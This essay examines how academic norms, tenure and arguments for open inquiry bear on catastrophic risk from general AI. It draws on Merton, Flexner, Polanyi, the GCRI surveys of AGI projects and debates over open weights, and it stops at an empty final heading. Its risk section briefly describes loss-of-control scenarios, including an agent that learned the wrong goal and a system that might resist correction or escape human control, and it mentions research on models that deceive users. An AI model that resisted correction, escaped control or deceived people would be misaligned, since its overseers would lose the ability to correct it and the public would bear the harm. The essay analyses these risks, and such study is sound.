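# Curiosity, open inquiry and catastrophic risk in academic research on general AI

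## How academic science rewards discovery and openness

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Many of the university researchers who work on it justify their work by the value of the knowledge it produces, whatever its uses. Astronomers and number theorists also give this curiosity-driven justification. Some scientists, however, believe that general AI could kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control. The question is whether the norms and rewards of university science encourage scholars to engage with that possibility or discourage them from doing so.

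### General AI and catastrophic risk

Researchers do not agree on where general AI begins. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the term is nebulous and proposed that a system qualifies if it can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a theory from psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, they split cognition into ten parts, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores now mainly illustrate the method.

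The method leaves out physical skills and measures systems against humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects it and several rival definitions, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. The paper proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. This disagreement matters less for judging danger than it might seem, because the danger depends on what a system can do, not on whether it meets a definition of general AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, avoids the question of definition by covering "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, which already exist.

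Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Authors differ on how severe the harm must be to count. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples, and treats existential risk as the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's long-term potential. Existential outcomes include extinction and, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the lasting disempowerment of humanity, in which people survive but no longer decide their own future.

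Someone might use a general AI system to cause such harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It is hard to assess how far material obstacles would still stop the novice. Such harm might also come from loss of control, in which a system comes to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. For this to happen, the system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the necessary access. The tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always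 lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, which is harmless in a game but might not be in a system capable enough to resist correction. Using evidence up to December 2025, the report judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control on this scale. Experts disagree about later systems. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

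### Merton's norms and the race for priority

The classic account of what scientists expect of one another is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote during the Second World War, when Nazi scientists were contrasting "Aryan" science with the work of Jews. Merton held that the goal of science is to extend certified knowledge, and argued that scientists share four norms that serve this goal and that they also believe to be right. He inferred the norms from what scientists praise and condemn, so they are evidence of a moral consensus and only indirectly of how scientists behave. Critics later proposed "counter-norms" that conflict with Merton's.

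Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it, and anyone with the talent can pursue a scientific career. Communal sharing, which Merton called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, means that findings belong to the whole community and that the discoverer keeps no special right to control their use. On disinterestedness, Merton thought science was distinctive because expert colleagues can check a result, so a scientist who cheats for personal gain has little prospect of success. He did not think scientists were unusually selfless, and he listed idle curiosity and a passion for knowledge among many motives that people have attributed to them. Organised scepticism is the practice of suspending judgement until a claim has been tested against evidence and logic, even where a church, government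 or business would prefer that nobody question it.

Merton explained scientists' concern with priority as a consequence of communal sharing. If scientists give up ownership of their discoveries, recognition is the only property they have left. Colleagues give recognition for original work that they have seen, so scientists compete to publish first. Merton therefore regarded priority disputes, such as the one between the supporters of Newton and of Leibniz over the calculus, as a normal product of the institution of science.

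Scientists who keep their discoveries to themselves fare badly under this arrangement. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, who did not share important discoveries. Colleagues could admire his talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton called the modesty seriously misplaced and quoted the novelist Aldous Huxley, who found such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton added that scientists meet this disapproval even when they have no ulterior motive. A researcher who withholds a result because it might help somebody do harm has a far better reason than Cavendish had, but other people can find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

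None of the four norms requires researchers to weigh possible harm before they study, build, publish or release something. After the war, Merton remarked in a footnote to the essay that the explosion at Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into an awareness of the social consequences of their work, but he did not add a fifth norm to address them.

The essay also traces the history of the idea that curiosity justifies research. Three centuries before Merton wrote, natural philosophers had to defend their work as a way to serve the economy and glorify God. As successes accumulated, scientists came to see science as an end in itself that needed no outside justification. On this account, the belief that knowledge justifies itself is partly a result of science's success. That doesn't make the belief wrong, but it suggests that scientists can be called upon to defend it again when their work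 frightens people.

### How tenure works

Universities turn recognition into a livelihood, in the United States largely through tenure. The standard terms are in the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), which the American Association of University Professors agreed with an association of colleges. The statement limits probation to seven years, after which a scholar should hold a permanent post that the university can end only for adequate cause, at retirement, or in a genuine financial emergency. A candidate denied tenure receives at least a year's notice before having to leave. According to *Academic Tenure and Academic Freedom* (1990), hundreds of colleges and universities adopted the statement in their own policies, often word for word.

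The statement gives two purposes for tenure: freedom in teaching, research and public life, and enough economic security to attract able people. Under the statement, scholars on probation should have the same academic freedom as everyone else. But they have less security, because within a few years their senior colleagues will decide whether they stay, based largely on what they have published.

The effect is clear in publication records. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) traced the output of 12,611 American faculty members from five years before tenure to five years after. On average, publication rates rose steeply during probation and peaked the year before tenure. The trend changed at tenure whether people won it six or fourteen years after the doctorate, so age is an unlikely explanation. After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory subjects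 such as biology and chemistry but fell in fields including mathematics, economics and sociology.

Tenure was also associated with a change of direction. About two thirds of the faculty took up at least one new topic within five years of tenure, though almost all kept at least one old topic. Their work became more novel relative to earlier science, but a smaller share of it reached the top 5% by citations. Tripodi and colleagues describe the later work as riskier, meaning more likely to fail, not more dangerous to the public. Their data cannot show whether job security makes scholars more careful about hazards. They do suggest that the pressure to publish is greatest while a researcher is building a programme of work, most of which will continue in some form after tenure.

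In AI, many of the publications that count are papers at large annual conferences. At one of these conferences, so many submissions to the position paper track appeared to break the policy on AI-generated text that the organisers no longer thought authors' own declarations were sufficient (NeurIPS, 2026). When software can write papers, the number a candidate has published is less useful to a committee that relies on it.

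### Studying, building, publishing and releasing

Debates about whether "research" on general AI should be free often fail to distinguish four acts: studying a question, building a system, publishing a method and releasing a working artefact. A scholar can study a question, such as how an AI system might come to deceive its users, with pencil and paper or by experimenting on existing systems. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This expense is one reason much of the work has moved to companies. Publishing a method means describing it well enough for others with the necessary data, computers and skill to repeat it. Releasing a working artefact removes most of those requirements. In AI the artefact is usually a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who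 has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Developers can choose how much access to give outsiders. They can keep a model private, let people query it over the internet, let people adjust it on the developer's own machines, or offer the weights for download, with or without the training data and code. Offering the weights differs most from the other options. A developer that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every user at once. Once the weights are public, a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already saved, and those people can remove the safeguards by training the model further.

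Suppose that a university group wants to know whether a model trained on viral genomes can predict which mutations would help a virus evade immunity. The answer matters for understanding how viruses evolve and for deciding which vaccines to prepare. The group can build the model and test it against known variants on its own computers, then publish how accurate the predictions were. It can therefore satisfy its curiosity without putting the model's weights on a public website, where somebody who wants a more dangerous virus could download them.

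There is a separate case for the upload. Other laboratories could check the result, as organised scepticism requires, and poorer ones could use a tool they could not afford to build. The group would have to weigh those benefits against the chance of misuse, which is a real concern for tools of this kind. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the larger report of the same name, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. Giving access to a few named reviewers might allow much of the checking at less risk.

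The four acts overlap somewhat. Thieves can take weights that nobody meant to release, so building a model already carries some of the risk of releasing it. A true finding can also be dangerous once it spreads, which is known as an information hazard. Even so, accepting that scholars may study anything does not require accepting that they may release anything, and much of the disagreement about academic AI is over how far along this sequence the freedom to inquire extends.

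### An institution that could help or hinder

A tenured professor can spend a career studying whether AI might end human life, even if most colleagues think the question foolish. In *Academic Freedom*, Levy (2026) describes academic freedom as letting scholars follow their own professional judgement, subject to their discipline's standards of method but to no orthodoxy about conclusions. The professor can also publish a warning for everyone to read and criticise, which the norms of communal sharing and organised scepticism both encourage.

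But the professor earned that protected post by publishing a great deal in a short time, and the doctoral students and junior colleagues in the same laboratory do not have one yet. If one of them spends six months considering whether a result is safe to make public, a rival may publish it first and take the credit. The standards of method can also work against the subject, because researchers who trust experiments will have difficulty judging claims about systems that do not exist yet. So academia protects people who ask unpopular questions about catastrophe but also gives them reasons to spend little time on those questions, and the rules alone do not determine which influence is stronger.

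Scholars hold four main views on open inquiry and catastrophic risk in research on general AI. Defenders of open inquiry think researchers should choose their own questions and publish what they find, including any dangers, because free criticism is the best way to correct mistakes. Advocates of restraint answer that some knowledge is hazardous enough that researchers should weigh the harm beforehand and sometimes hold back. Others doubt that either ideal explains much of what academics do, and point instead to careers and funding. A fourth group thinks catastrophic risk from general AI is too speculative, or too remote compared with present harms, to deserve much attention from other scholars.

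## What academic projects to build general AI say about their aims and about safety

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation that works on threats to human civilisation, has twice tried to list every project that aims to build general AI. Baum identified 45 projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). Academic projects tended to state the goal of advancing knowledge and were less likely to be active on safety than corporate projects, which tended to state the goal of benefiting humanity. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum searched more widely for the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020), found 72 projects in 37 countries and reported much the same pattern.

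The survey's individual entries give much less support than its summary suggests to the idea that scholars who value knowledge for its own sake tend to overlook danger. If the pattern is real, it might mean that they do.

### How the surveys worked

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched the journal and conference proceedings of the AGI field, earlier technical reviews, Google and Google Scholar. Unlike Baum, they also used Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a website where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had issued any public update, even a blog post, between 2018 and 2020.

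Fitzgerald and colleagues included projects to build something that other people regard as AGI, such as a computer model of the whole human mind, even if the researchers did not call it AGI. But they left out work on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, unless the researchers explicitly said they were trying to build general AI. There was too much deep learning research to examine project by project.

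Much of the difference between the two surveys comes from new search tools, which turned up 26 of the 39 projects missing from the 2017 list. To separate real change from better searching, Fitzgerald and colleagues also made a new list for 2017, with 70 projects instead of 45. Compared with that new list, the number of academic projects fell from 21 in 2017 to 15 in 2020, while the number at private companies rose from 32 to 39.

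For each project, they recorded the type of institution, open-source code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. They used only public material, mostly in English, and acknowledged that others might interpret it differently.

A goal counted as "intellectualist" if a team wanted to build general AI as an intellectual achievement or use it for intellectual purposes. A "humanitarian" goal was to benefit humanity as a whole, for example by curing disease. A project could have several goals, but the project or its members had to state each one explicitly. Even a company that was obviously trying to sell a product did not get the label "profit" unless it named profit as a goal.

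Fitzgerald and colleagues gave each project one label for safety. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to address the safety of general AI, "moderate" projects acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts, and "dismissive" projects argued that the concern was mistaken. Projects were labeled "unspecified" if the researchers found too little to judge. Their summary calls active and moderate projects "engaged" and all the rest "not engaged", which puts a team that had published nothing about safety in the same group as a team that had ridiculed the subject.

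### What the counts show

The table gives counts from the entries in the 2020 survey's appendix. Soar, a University of Michigan project with a spin-off company, is in both columns.

| | Academic (15 projects) | Corporate (45 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectualist goal | 12 | 11 |
| Humanitarian goal | 6 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 5 | 10 |
| Moderate on safety | 1 | 10 |
| Dismissive of safety concerns | 0 | 4 |
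| Safety unspecified | 9 | 21 |
| Open-source code | 11 | 16 |

Academic and corporate projects differed clearly in their stated goals but much less in their records on safety. A third of the academic projects were active on safety, compared with 22% of the corporate ones. Including projects with moderate engagement brings the figures to 40% and 44%. In a similar comparison that left out projects split between types of institution, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 5 of 13 academic projects and 19 of 42 corporate ones were engaged on safety, a small difference given how few projects there were.

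They nevertheless emphasised two clusters. Fifteen corporate projects, including DeepMind and OpenAI, had humanitarian goals and engaged with safety, while seven academic projects had intellectualist goals and did not. But another five academic projects had intellectualist goals and were active on safety, and 25 corporate projects, many of them small, did not engage with safety.

Projects' engagement with safety varied more with their stated goals than with their type of institution. Of the 20 projects with only humanitarian goals, 11 were engaged, compared with 4 of the 11 with only intellectualist goals. Much of this difference came from corporate projects, where 15 of the 26 with a humanitarian goal were engaged, compared with 5 of the 19 without one.

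Academic projects were also much more open. Eleven of the 15 had put source code online, compared with 16 of the 45 corporate projects, as one would expect from Merton's norm of communal sharing. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no significant change in the number of open-source projects between 2017 and 2020, and inferred that the debate over whether AI researchers should publish everything had not yet affected the field much.

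### What evidence the labels rest on

ACT-R, led by John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University, is typical of the academic cluster. It is a theory of human cognition and software for simulating it. Fitzgerald and colleagues called its goal intellectualist because the main description on its website discussed only academic research and mentioned no wider effects. They marked safety as unspecified and added no comment.

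ACT-R is also one of six American academic projects with known military connections, mostly research funding. ACT-R, CLARION at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Sigma at the University of Southern California, and Soar did not engage with safety. The money went mainly to basic science, although Soar's spin-off company advertised military applications. The other two projects, Leabra and LIDA, were active on safety. So were three of the nine academic projects without known military connections. The proportion is a third in both groups, so there is no sign here that military money made academics quieter about danger.

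LIDA, led by Stan Franklin at the University of Memphis, is an exception to the academic cluster. Fitzgerald and colleagues labelled its goals both humanitarian and intellectualist, and called it active on safety. Its website stated that the group wanted "a full cognitive model of how minds work". The US Navy had used one of the group's earlier systems to assign jobs. Members of the group had argued in a paper that robots need ethics to keep their actions beneficial to humans, and had discussed how hard it is to define human ethics precisely enough to program. Franklin had also worked with ethicists on how general AI could make correct moral decisions.

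AIXI shows how easily a search of this kind can miss relevant work. It is a mathematical design for the most intelligent possible agent, assuming unlimited computing power, and is led by Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University. Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey marked it as unspecified on safety, although Hutter had co-written a 2018 review of research on the safety of general AI that cited Baum's earlier survey. Baum had similarly labeled Leabra unspecified after overlooking a 2017 paper with some initial ideas for making brain-like AI safer, and the 2020 survey changed that label to active. If Hutter's review earned AIXI the same label, 6 of the 15 academic projects would be active on safety.

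The "active" label also covers very different activities. FLOWERS, a French robotics project, received it for work on safety in human-robot interaction, which has little to do with catastrophe. Cognitive Science & Solutions, an American company, received it for advertising its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Susaro, another company, was labelled active because it promised unprecedented safety, although its leader had dismissed AI doomsday scenarios as "logically incoherent". The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, was labelled unspecified even though it had published a report that discussed restricting military uses of openly published science. That report dealt with a different kind of harm from the one Fitzgerald and colleagues were looking for.

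### Does curiosity explain the silence?

Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that a team with intellectual motives is more likely to consider general AI worth building for its own sake and to pay little attention to the dangers. This is plausible, but the academic entries do not support it. All five academic projects that were active on safety had an intellectualist goal. They included three of the six projects whose only stated goal was intellectualist and two of the six that combined it with another goal. These numbers are too small to show that curiosity helps, and nearly all the academic projects had an intellectualist goal, so there are hardly any others to compare them with.

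The subject of the research may be a better explanation. Several academic projects were cognitive architectures, which are models of how the parts of a mind work together. Their builders often wanted to understand people, and a psychologist trying to predict how long people take to recall a word has little reason to publish a plan for preventing human extinction. Ten of the 15 projects had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer.

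Some of the builders also doubted that their field would produce anything dangerous. Paul Rosenbloom, who led Sigma, wondered in a 2013 interview "whether superhuman general intelligence is even possible", though he discussed some of the consequences and said he had no particular expertise on the matter. Pei Wang of Temple University, who suggested in 2011 that his project NARS might reach human-level AI by 2021, also wrote about how to keep such a system under control. Researchers' attention to safety may depend on how soon they expect to succeed, though two people are too few to show a trend.

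Companies have reasons to advertise good intentions. Customers and investors read their websites, and a page about benefiting humanity takes little effort to write. Only 3 of the 45 corporate projects named profit as a goal, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that the real number may be larger. If companies leave out a motive that many of them presumably have, they may also exaggerate their concern for safety. The survey found another 39 projects, mostly small companies, that claimed to focus on general AI or something related but showed little or no sign of working on it. Some may have used the term to attract attention.

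Academics write mainly for colleagues, and a laboratory's website may list only papers and software. A research group could discuss safety every week without this appearing in the survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend interviews. Their data show that academic and corporate builders described their aims differently, but not that academics cared less about safety, let alone that curiosity was the cause.

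### How academics write about the ethics of general AI

A 2021 discourse analysis, a close reading of texts to identify their themes, looked at academics who do write about the dangers. The researcher collected 81 articles and books on the ethics of general AI: 38 from a database of engineering literature, 39 from a database of philosophy and 4 from both.

The technical and philosophical writers alike treated existential risk as the central ethical issue and thought that people alive today have obligations to future generations. So a technical background does not prevent scholars from taking catastrophe seriously.

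Technical and philosophical writers disagreed about who should be in charge. The technical writers wanted to give technical experts more authority because they feared that politicians would respond to public anxiety and the next election. The philosophical writers preferred more public participation. They doubted that the people who build a technology are especially good at using power responsibly, and some questioned whether anyone can be an expert on a machine that does not exist. Academic researchers can accept that their work is dangerous and still believe that they, not outsiders, should decide what to do about it.

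The two groups also differed over what ethics to give a machine. The technical writers were more favourable to fixed rules than the philosophical writers were, partly as a guard against the worst outcomes. The researcher had expected the technical writers to judge actions by their consequences instead. The philosophical writers objected that an intelligent system could find loopholes in the rules or ignore them. The technical writers were also more hopeful that general AI could discover objective moral facts, while the philosophical writers worried that a system might wrongly believe it had found such facts and impose them on everyone.

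The researcher searched for work on ethics, so everyone in the sample had already chosen to write about the subject. The results therefore cannot show how many academics ignore it, which would require surveys of individual researchers. The division by database is also rough, since Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is quoted on both sides.

### After 2020

The number of academic projects was already falling by 2020, mainly because their leaders had left. Itamar Arel, who had run the DeSTIN project at the University of Tennessee, had moved to industry. Stuart Shapiro of the State University of New York at Buffalo had retired, and his project, SNePS, was inactive. Hutter was on leave at DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues expected further losses as other senior academics retired. The Human Brain Project, one of only two large academic projects on the list, had a ten-year funding commitment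 due to end around 2023.

*Artificial Intelligence*, GCRI's web page about its work, features the 2020 edition of the survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues collected most of their data between June and September 2020, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. More seriously, they left out most deep learning, the method behind today's leading general-purpose systems, so many of the academics whose research contributed to those systems would not have been in the survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues recognised that their findings would be substantially different if deep learning could lead to general AI.

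*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares academic and corporate papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. Academic institutions published more papers overall, but the companies' papers on safety and reliability received more citations in total. This does not mean that the academics were less concerned, because corporate papers were more likely to be among the most cited even after accounting for their topic, and a paper on reliability may have nothing to do with catastrophe.

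Companies' safety research has gaps too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identifies three: simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour in AI, which researchers can use to test safety techniques; risks from interactions between AI systems; and designs that are safe from the start, for instance because of a formal proof that a system will behave in certain ways. Academics could do much of this work without building a leading system.

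## The case for open inquiry

Most of the academic projects in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's survey named knowledge as a goal and put their code online. Many scholars would defend both choices on principle. They can argue that knowledge is good in itself, that nobody can foresee which research will prove useful, that scientists coordinate their work best without a director, and that universities cannot find the truth if governments, churches or companies tell them what to conclude. The classic statements of the case date from 1939 to 1962, when the obvious threats to science were dictatorships and wartime controls. The worst dangers they discuss are weapons, which somebody has to decide to use.

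### Knowledge as an end in itself

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued that a poem, a symphony, a mathematical truth and a new scientific fact need no further justification, and that a university that sets people free to pursue them has done its job even if nothing useful follows. People remember him mainly for arguing that idle curiosity produces useful results, but he denied that those results were what justified it. He ran the Institute on the same principle. When a Harvard professor with a stipend to go there asked about his duties, Flexner told him that he had none, "only opportunities".

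General AI has a good claim to this kind of respect. People have long wondered what intelligence is and whether anything but a living creature could have it. Building a thinking machine and understanding how it worked would go a long way towards an answer. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that the scientific value of a result includes its accuracy, its importance to the wider system of knowledge and the intrinsic interest of its subject. He thought the public shared this interest, and cited the excitement in newspapers about new theories in astronomy. He argued that universities should have the courage to ask voters for support on those grounds.

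If the aim is understanding, studying and publishing serve it directly. Building a system also helps when a theory of the mind is too complicated to check any other way, which is one reason psychologists write simulations. But a modest simulation may be enough to check the theory, and none of this requires releasing the system to the public.

Flexner admitted that freedom would have drawbacks, but he listed only a few harmless cranks and some wasted money. He argued that chemists had studied carbon compounds innocently, that politicians and soldiers had abused the resulting explosives, and that scientists were no more to blame than they were for an earthquake or a flood. That defence depends on someone else choosing to do harm, and if a general AI system escaped its makers' control, there would be no such person. Even if the knowledge is worth a great risk to the scientist, it does not follow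 that the scientist may impose that risk on strangers. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has raised a similar objection on behalf of people whom research would leave worse off.

### Uses that nobody foresees

Flexner asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Marconi, for the radio. Flexner replied that Marconi had only added the last technical detail, a receiver that was soon obsolete. He gave the real credit to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the mathematics in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves in the late 1880s. Neither had considered practical uses. Flexner had many similar examples, including the theory of probability, which mathematicians interested in gambling developed and insurers now rely on. A manager who had asked these people to justify their work by its applications might well have stopped it.

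*Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945) made this reasoning the basis of a national policy. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, wrote it after President Roosevelt asked him how to keep science strong in peacetime. Bush argued that many of the most important discoveries come from experiments with a quite different purpose. Nobody can predict what a particular investigation will find, but if there are enough of them, some are bound to produce useful results. Many leaders of the work on radar had studied the atomic nucleus before the war. Bush concluded that the government should pay for basic research and leave its method and scope to the universities. Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later, with a narrower role than he had proposed.

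Neither Flexner nor Bush counted the failures. Flexner picked famous successes, and Bush gave no figures for what he called a statistical certainty. Their reasoning is still sound for ordinary research. Suppose a funder supports a hundred projects, five of which will lead to something valuable, and nobody can tell which five. Cutting the projects that look useless will probably cut some of the five, while the others can at worst waste their grants. But if one of the hundred could cause a catastrophe, far more than a grant could be lost, and the gains from the successful projects may not make up for it. A defender of open inquiry can answer that if nobody can foresee harm either, trying to steer away from it is hopeless.

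The strength of that answer depends on how far the research has gone. In January 1945 a BBC radio programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and within months the first atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi concluded that Einstein could not possibly have foreseen this forty years earlier, when a dozen or more major discoveries were still to be made. He was surely right about Einstein, but by January 1945 thousands of people were already building the bomb in secret, and the physicists among them knew what it was for. A mathematician who proves a theorem about learning today is roughly in Einstein's position, while a team that sets out to build a machine with the full range of human abilities is closer to the position of the bomb's designers, even if it cannot list every use.

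Unpredictability is therefore a strong reason not to restrict early study. It is also a reason to publish, since someone else had to read about Hertz's waves before they could be put to use. It is a weaker defence of building a system with a known purpose. Users find uses for a released model that its makers did not expect, but the makers cannot take the model back if something unexpected goes wrong. Bush wanted the government to publish most wartime research quickly, but he accepted that some had to stay secret and proposed a board of military and civilian scientific members to decide which.

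### Coordination without a director

Polanyi was mainly concerned with how scientists divide up their work. He compared them to a group trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. The quickest way is for everyone to work in sight of the others and add a piece wherever they see an opening, which scientists do by reading one another's results. If they split up the pieces and work in separate rooms, few of the pieces in any one pile will fit together. If one person directs every move, the group can achieve only what that person could achieve alone. Polanyi also compared science to a market, where prices let buyers and sellers adjust to each other without anyone planning the outcome. He thought central direction would bring science virtually to a standstill.

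Much of Polanyi's evidence came from British committees. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, began listing neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi found the chemists' list vague and trivial, and their main recommendation never reached him at Manchester, although he was a professor of physical chemistry. One weak exercise is not much evidence for a general law, and Bush, who also distrusted central control, gave a counterexample. The American government had coordinated the work on penicillin and got it from the laboratory to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken. Direction seems to work better when people already know what they want to make, which is more often true of building than of studying. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic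 influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions need moderating.

The jigsaw analogy mainly supports publishing. Helpers who hide their pieces slow everybody down, and so does a company that develops its methods in secret. The comparison with a market also exposes a weakness, because prices often leave out harm to third parties, such as the neighbours of a factory that pollutes a river. Similarly, scientists who adjust to one another's results learn what is true and interesting, but not necessarily who might get hurt, and the people at risk take no part in this exchange. A published warning can help, because other scientists can respond to it as they would to any result.

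Polanyi also thought that society could not shape the progress of science, but that it might come to abhor that progress and stop whole branches of it, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics. He described this as killing or mutilating science, so he was not recommending it. But someone who considers general AI too dangerous to build could accept everything he wrote about coordination and still want that one branch closed.

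### Protection from outside power

People with power over scholars often have an interest in what the scholars conclude, and a university that gives in to them will be a poor guide to the truth. Bush expected much new knowledge to arouse opposition because it challenges current beliefs or practice. *The pursuit of knowledge in a democracy* describes academic disciplines as communities of skilled critics who maintain standards for reasonable belief. It finds an early version of the ideal in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a 1626 story about a research college free from outside limits. Although Bacon's researchers are free to study what they choose, they confer about which discoveries to publish and swear to conceal the others.

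Levy finds considerable agreement on what academic freedom protects, but much less on whose freedom it is or why it matters. Some regard it as a right of universities or disciplines, and others as a privilege of the profession, a code of professional ethics or a special kind of human right. Its defenders may value it for its own sake, or because it helps people find the truth, supports democracy or advances social reform. In *Versions of Academic Freedom*, Stanley Fish criticises the title of a 2009 essay for calling academic freedom a universal ideal before the essay has given any reason to think so.

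What academic freedom covers in AI research depends on why it is justified. If its purpose is to find the truth, it covers an experiment on how models deceive people and the paper that reports it, because colleagues need to read the work to correct it. It covers the release of a model only to the extent that others need the model to check the claims. If its purpose is to support democracy, there is an extra reason to publish warnings that voters ought to hear. Neither justification gives scholars a right to endanger people without their consent, and no university thinks that academic freedom allows a professor to test a drug on unwilling patients.

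On Levy's account, academic freedom belongs to scholars in universities, so a company cannot claim it for a product. It also includes disciplines' freedom to govern themselves. A discipline that expected its members to consider possible harm before releasing a model would arguably be exercising academic freedom, as long as it did not forbid any conclusions.

### Openness in AI

Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, defends openness in *The World Is Something We Make* (2026). He credits much of the progress in AI to what the statistician David Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers worked on the same public tasks, competed on the same benchmarks and shared their code, so that anyone could rerun a rival's method and try to improve it. Recht traces the practice to work on digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s and thinks it effectively solved protein structure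 prediction. It also let outsiders audit the technology. With large language models, he argues, the field turned sharply towards closed development by a few organisations, and he wants researchers to build a truly open language model.

This extends Polanyi's jigsaw analogy from papers to code. But there is now reason to doubt that openness is what makes AI advance quickly. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the top eight models on one leaderboard are all closed, although open ones trail by only a few months. Even if openness does speed up progress, that won't reassure people who fear general AI. Openness also makes it easier for others to check the work, and this benefit is more relevant to catastrophic risk.

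Replication requires more than many "open" models provide. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture for Harvard's course on AI safety, Nathan Lambert distinguished open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists replication among the benefits of releasing weights but concedes that weights alone are not enough to repeat the whole training process. However, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that independent researchers recreated OpenAI's early model GPT-2 from the company's technical reports alone. It also advises social scientists to start with small, open models, which suggests that much academic work can be reproducible without the release of the most capable models.

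Weights are more useful for finding faults. Outside auditors can use them to look for bugs and biases and to compare a model's behaviour with its developer's claims. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that researchers with the weights can also mount stronger attacks on a model and study its inner workings more thoroughly. A developer could give the same access to a few selected experts, but it would usually be choosing its own critics. Researchers find more faults when access is wider, but only after the model has been released.

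### Openness as a check on power

Of these arguments, the one about power supports release most directly. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that researchers at universities with little money often depend on free versions of commercial systems, which companies can restrict, slow down or withdraw at any time. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) extends the argument to politics and presents open models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian governments.

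Keeping a model closed also exposes people to risks they did not choose, so defenders of open inquiry have a good answer to the problem of consent. A company that builds a dangerous system in private puts strangers at risk without letting them inspect it, and the public never agreed that a handful of companies should control AI.

But releasing a model spreads its use more widely than it spreads control over AI. Most of the open-weight models that Lambert lists come from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which can stop releasing new ones at any time. Shreeharsh Kelkar, a colleague of Recht's, warns in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* (2026) that the campaign for open-source software set out to free computer users but ended up freeing programmers. The participants in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) broadly agreed that openness is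 key to taking power away from dominant actors, but not on how much of it is desirable or when to constrain it.

Breaking a monopoly may well be worth some misuse if the model released can do only limited harm. But when a model could help to kill millions, the potential victims have to trust every stranger who downloads it. Universities could reduce their dependence on companies in other ways, for example by building their own models and releasing only those they judged safe enough.

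### Scholars who study catastrophe

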